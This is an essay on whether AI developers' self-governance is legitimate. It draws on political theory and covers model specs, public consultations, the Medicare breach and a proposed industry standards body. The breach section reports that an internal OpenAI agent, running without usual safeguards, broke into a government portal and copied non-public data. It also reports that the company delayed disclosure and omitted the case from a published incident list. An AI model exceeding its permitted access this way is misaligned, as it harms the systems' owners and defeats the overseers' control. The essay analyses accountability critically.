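In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of legitimacy. A rule has *input legitimacy* if it reflects the will of the people it binds, and *output legitimacy* if it serves their common interest. Companies have no voters, so their rules have to rely mainly on output legitimacy.

Companies can justify some rules by their results more easily than others. Almost everyone wants a chatbot to refuse to help make a biological weapon, so a company that enforces such a rule well can claim to serve a common interest. But people disagree about how a chatbot should discuss abortion, blasphemy or a disputed border. A result that some users consider good will seem bad to others, and a company cannot determine whose view should prevail from results alone.

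Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a more detailed test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They thought global democracy out of reach for now, so they asked for less:

- Democratic states continue to consent to the institution.
- It does not persist in serious injustice.
- It provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide much better.
- Its conduct matches its own stated goals and procedures.
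- It is open enough for outsiders to check these things, dispute its goals and get them revised.

Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies that states created, such as the World Trade Organization. AI companies meet the condition on benefits most easily where there is no public rule, so their claim to legitimacy weakens as governments legislate. They do worst on openness, because outsiders depend on the companies for most of the evidence. Consent is also doubtful, because a government that has never objected to a usage policy may not have read it.

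Ruth Grant and Keohane (2005) asked who has the right to hold powerful actors accountable, meaning to judge their conduct against a standard and sanction them if they fall short. On the *delegation* model, this right belongs to those who entrusted the actors with power, while on the *participation* model it belongs to those whom their decisions affect. The World Bank, for example, answers to the governments that fund it, but since 1993 it has also had an inspection panel that hears complaints from people its projects may have harmed. An AI developer answers to its investors, its customers and the courts of its home state, but most people abroad who never bought its products have no comparable way to complain.

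### Erman and Furendal's argument

The political theorists Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, argue that companies cannot make up for the lack of democracy at the global level. Their argument has four premises:

1. Governance is democratic to the extent that the people it affects have a say in it, directly or indirectly, on equal terms.
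2. Anyone who decides on behalf of others needs their authorisation. It can be direct, as when EU citizens elect the European Parliament, or indirect, as when their governments appoint members of the European Commission.
3. Nobody has authorised AI companies in either way. When officials invite them into a negotiation, they represent only themselves.
4. Good conduct cannot replace authorisation. A company that faithfully passed on citizens' concerns would still not have received its authority from those citizens.

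They conclude that companies are not "democratic agents" and can at most be "agents of democracy", which strengthen values such as transparency and accountability and so make later democratisation easier. Companies can play this role only if their commitments are sincere.

The third premise would no longer hold if states delegated authority to a company. Erman and Furendal reply that states usually choose bodies with a moral mission, such as the Red Cross, which monitors compliance with the Geneva Conventions. But under the Kyoto Protocol, states delegated checks on climate projects to private firms. Those firms applied goals that states had set, whereas AI developers set many of their own.

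The first two premises are so demanding that few international bodies satisfy them. Many UN members have unelected governments, which have no democratic authorisation to pass on. A mandate from the General Assembly would therefore be only partly democratic, though still much broader than a company's.

The strongest objection is that a company may have to act before any public body can. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, no agency was ready to make that decision. Even while waiting for a mandate, the company would have had to either release the model or hold it back.

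Erman and Furendal allow that companies may help to produce better outcomes, and deny only that this makes governance more democratic. Urgency justifies a single decision better than a permanent rule, just as a doctor may treat an unconscious patient without consent but has to ask once the patient wakes up. Developers have known since at least 2023 that they would face decisions about dangerous models, and some of them lobbied against laws that would have given public bodies more control.

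### Rules for what a model says

Developers also publish documents that define how their models should behave. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Both companies use these texts in training, so the rules shape the models' answers.

The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's rules above the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, and the developer's instructions above the user's. If Kenya's health ministry built an advice service on the model, the ministry would count as the developer, and OpenAI's rules would override its own. The ministry could choose another supplier or run an open-weight model, but a Kenyan whose employer, bank or government has already chosen OpenAI usually can't make that choice.

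Publishing the rules helps a company meet Buchanan and Keohane's conditions on openness and on matching conduct to stated goals, since anyone can compare a model's answers with the text. But it does not give critics a way to get the text changed. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. This limits Anthropic if training makes Claude follow it, but Anthropic also writes the document and trains the model.

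### Asking the public

Several companies have tried to get some input legitimacy by consulting the public.

| Exercise | Participants | Countries | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 people | United States | One principle, on disability rights, entered the constitution for Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023–24 | Ten funded teams, which recruited their own participants | Team members from 12 countries | OpenAI set up a team to work on public input; no rule is known to have changed |
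| Meta's community forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 people | Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | No rule is known to have changed |
| OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec, 2025 | More than 1,000 people | About 20 | OpenAI made some amendments and declined or postponed others |

Anthropic's experiment went furthest technically. The company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a sample of Americans what rules an AI system should follow. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution. It overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by roughly half but put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics, but the one trained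 on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

The experiment showed that a company can train a model on rules the public helped to write without making it less capable. However, Anthropic did not replace its constitution with the public's version. The participants were also all American, although Claude has users in many countries.

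OpenAI received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries and gave ten teams $100,000 each to develop ways of consulting people. The number of applications shows wide interest, but the grants funded research and gave the people consulted no power to decide. In the 2025 survey, participants mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI chose which of their disagreements to act on.

A company's panel reports to the company, which chose the questions and can ignore the answers. This is a bigger problem than a small sample. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had only 99 ordinary members when it recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion in 2017, but its recommendation then went to an elected parliament and a referendum. In Erman and Furendal's terms, a company with such a panel has acted as an agent of democracy without becoming a democratic agent. It could go further by promising in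 advance to adopt any principle that wins, say, two-thirds support in every country consulted, unless it publishes a reason for refusing.

### Checks inside the company

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the company's board. Its trustees hold no shares in the company, which gives them some independence from investors. But the trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The people Claude affects have no part in choosing the trustees or changing the Trust's powers.

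OpenAI's experience suggests that internal powers to check a company's leaders can be hard to use. In November 2023 the board of its controlling non-profit dismissed Sam Altman, but reinstated him within five days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. The directors had the legal right to remove him but depended on people who wanted him to stay. Even an effective internal check would make a company answer only to its own trustees or directors, so someone harmed in another country would need a different remedy.

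### The Medicare portal

Australia found out in 2026 how little a government can demand from a foreign developer whose AI agent breaches its systems. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia. It copied non-public data and read parts of the portal's program files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

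OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company told Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles had met Altman about a week before the email, according to the aggregator HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

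Australia could not compel earlier notice. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that notification was at their own discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australian privacy law requires an organisation to report serious breaches of the personal data it holds, but does not require the intruder to report anything, and this breach apparently involved no personal data.

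Punishment was also doubtful. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, but an Associated Press account relayed by Arab48 calls this unclear. The main difficulty is probably intent, since computer-crime offences usually require that a person meant to gain access, and nobody at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agent to break in. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government owned the portal and could have reported one, so the gap in the law was not the only reason OpenAI escaped prosecution.

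The parliamentary hearing took place in Sydney on 6 October. A committee can normally summon people in Australia but has little practical means of forcing executives to come from abroad. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, did testify and said the company's response had not been good enough (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026)). He said that OpenAI now monitored its models in real time during tests, and that this had enabled it to report another intrusion, in New South Wales, within 48 hours.

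Grant and Keohane would call this reputational accountability. It seems to have changed OpenAI's conduct, since 48 hours is a great improvement on 83 days. But reputational accountability depends on the public learning of an incident. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Services Australia about the Medicare case, but days later left it off a list of incidents that it published with its reporting protocol. A company also has to choose which incidents matter. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had gone beyond acceptable bounds.

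On 10 November the government announced that it would replace this discretion with law. Frontier developers operating in Australia would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government had not yet set the penalties or defined a frontier company, a reportable incident or "rapidly". In September a minister had hoped to introduce bills by the end of the year, but by November the government planned to introduce them in 2027.

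The government also has to decide how far to protect companies that report their own incidents. A developer that expects prosecution may not report, but full immunity would remove the sanction that Grant and Keohane consider part of accountability. A review commissioned after the breach recommended exploring limits on how officials may use such reports. One workable rule would protect only companies that report within the deadline. This rule would still do little about a developer with no Australian business, whose agent can reach an Australian website just as easily.

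### A self-regulator on the FINRA model

Australia is writing its reporting rules while the American companies Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan their own. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body that would test the most powerful models before release, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three companies were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

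By late September the companies had provisionally named their organization the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order lacked support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) reports that the White House told the companies to agree on standards among themselves before it would do more. By early December, no reliable source had reported a launch.

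The table compares the plan with its model.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A 1938 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act, which allows registered associations of brokers | None |
| Public supervisor | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves most rules and hears appeals | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost every firm that trades securities with the public | Undecided; Meta and many open-model developers were expected to be outside the first evaluations |
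| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | Not set out |
| Tasks | Writes rules, examines firms and disciplines them | Would set rules for testing and incident reports, spell out how companies should meet their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors; whether it would test models itself was undecided |

The most serious difference is the lack of a public supervisor. In 1996 the SEC censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to act against Nasdaq dealers who had coordinated their prices, and the association agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement. The private regulator had been too lenient with its own members, and the SEC had the power to intervene. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

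FINRA's sanctions have force because membership is compulsory. An expelled broker can no longer sell securities to the public, whereas a developer expelled from the Authority could release its next model the same day. The Authority might still gain some influence by certifying the auditors that signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hire. But those auditors are due by the end of 2026 and may start work before the Authority exists.

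Supporters have a good practical case. Hassabis argued that serious testing needs a lot of money, most of it from industry, to attract specialists and pay for computing power. Some members of the working group doubted that the government's testing centre had the resources for increasingly complex tests. A common standard would also make developers' results comparable.

Critics object mainly to who would be in charge. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the leading laboratories of forming a "cartel", a concern related to the dispute over antitrust exemptions. Others feared that the Authority would exclude open-model developers from writing standards that might later apply to them. Görgen objects that companies that concealed incidents should not write the rules for reporting them, and that Global South governments are absent from the talks. The choice of leaders could ease some of these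 concerns, but not all the candidates under discussion were independent. 李 lists Beth Barnes of METR as a possible scientific adviser, but also Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's foundation.

The companies cannot give themselves statutory backing, but they could adopt several of FINRA's other features by contract. They could give independent members a majority on the board, agree in advance to pay fines, and let the Authority publish its findings without their approval. Those terms would make the Authority stricter than most voluntary schemes, which have a poor record when they lack outside checks.

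Even an exact copy of FINRA would answer to American officials. Governments abroad could set conditions for relying on its work. Australia, for instance, could refuse to accept audits by certified auditors unless the Authority's rules required developers to report any intrusion into Australian systems directly to the Australian regulator. This would put more pressure on the Authority if the EU and Japan made the same demand.
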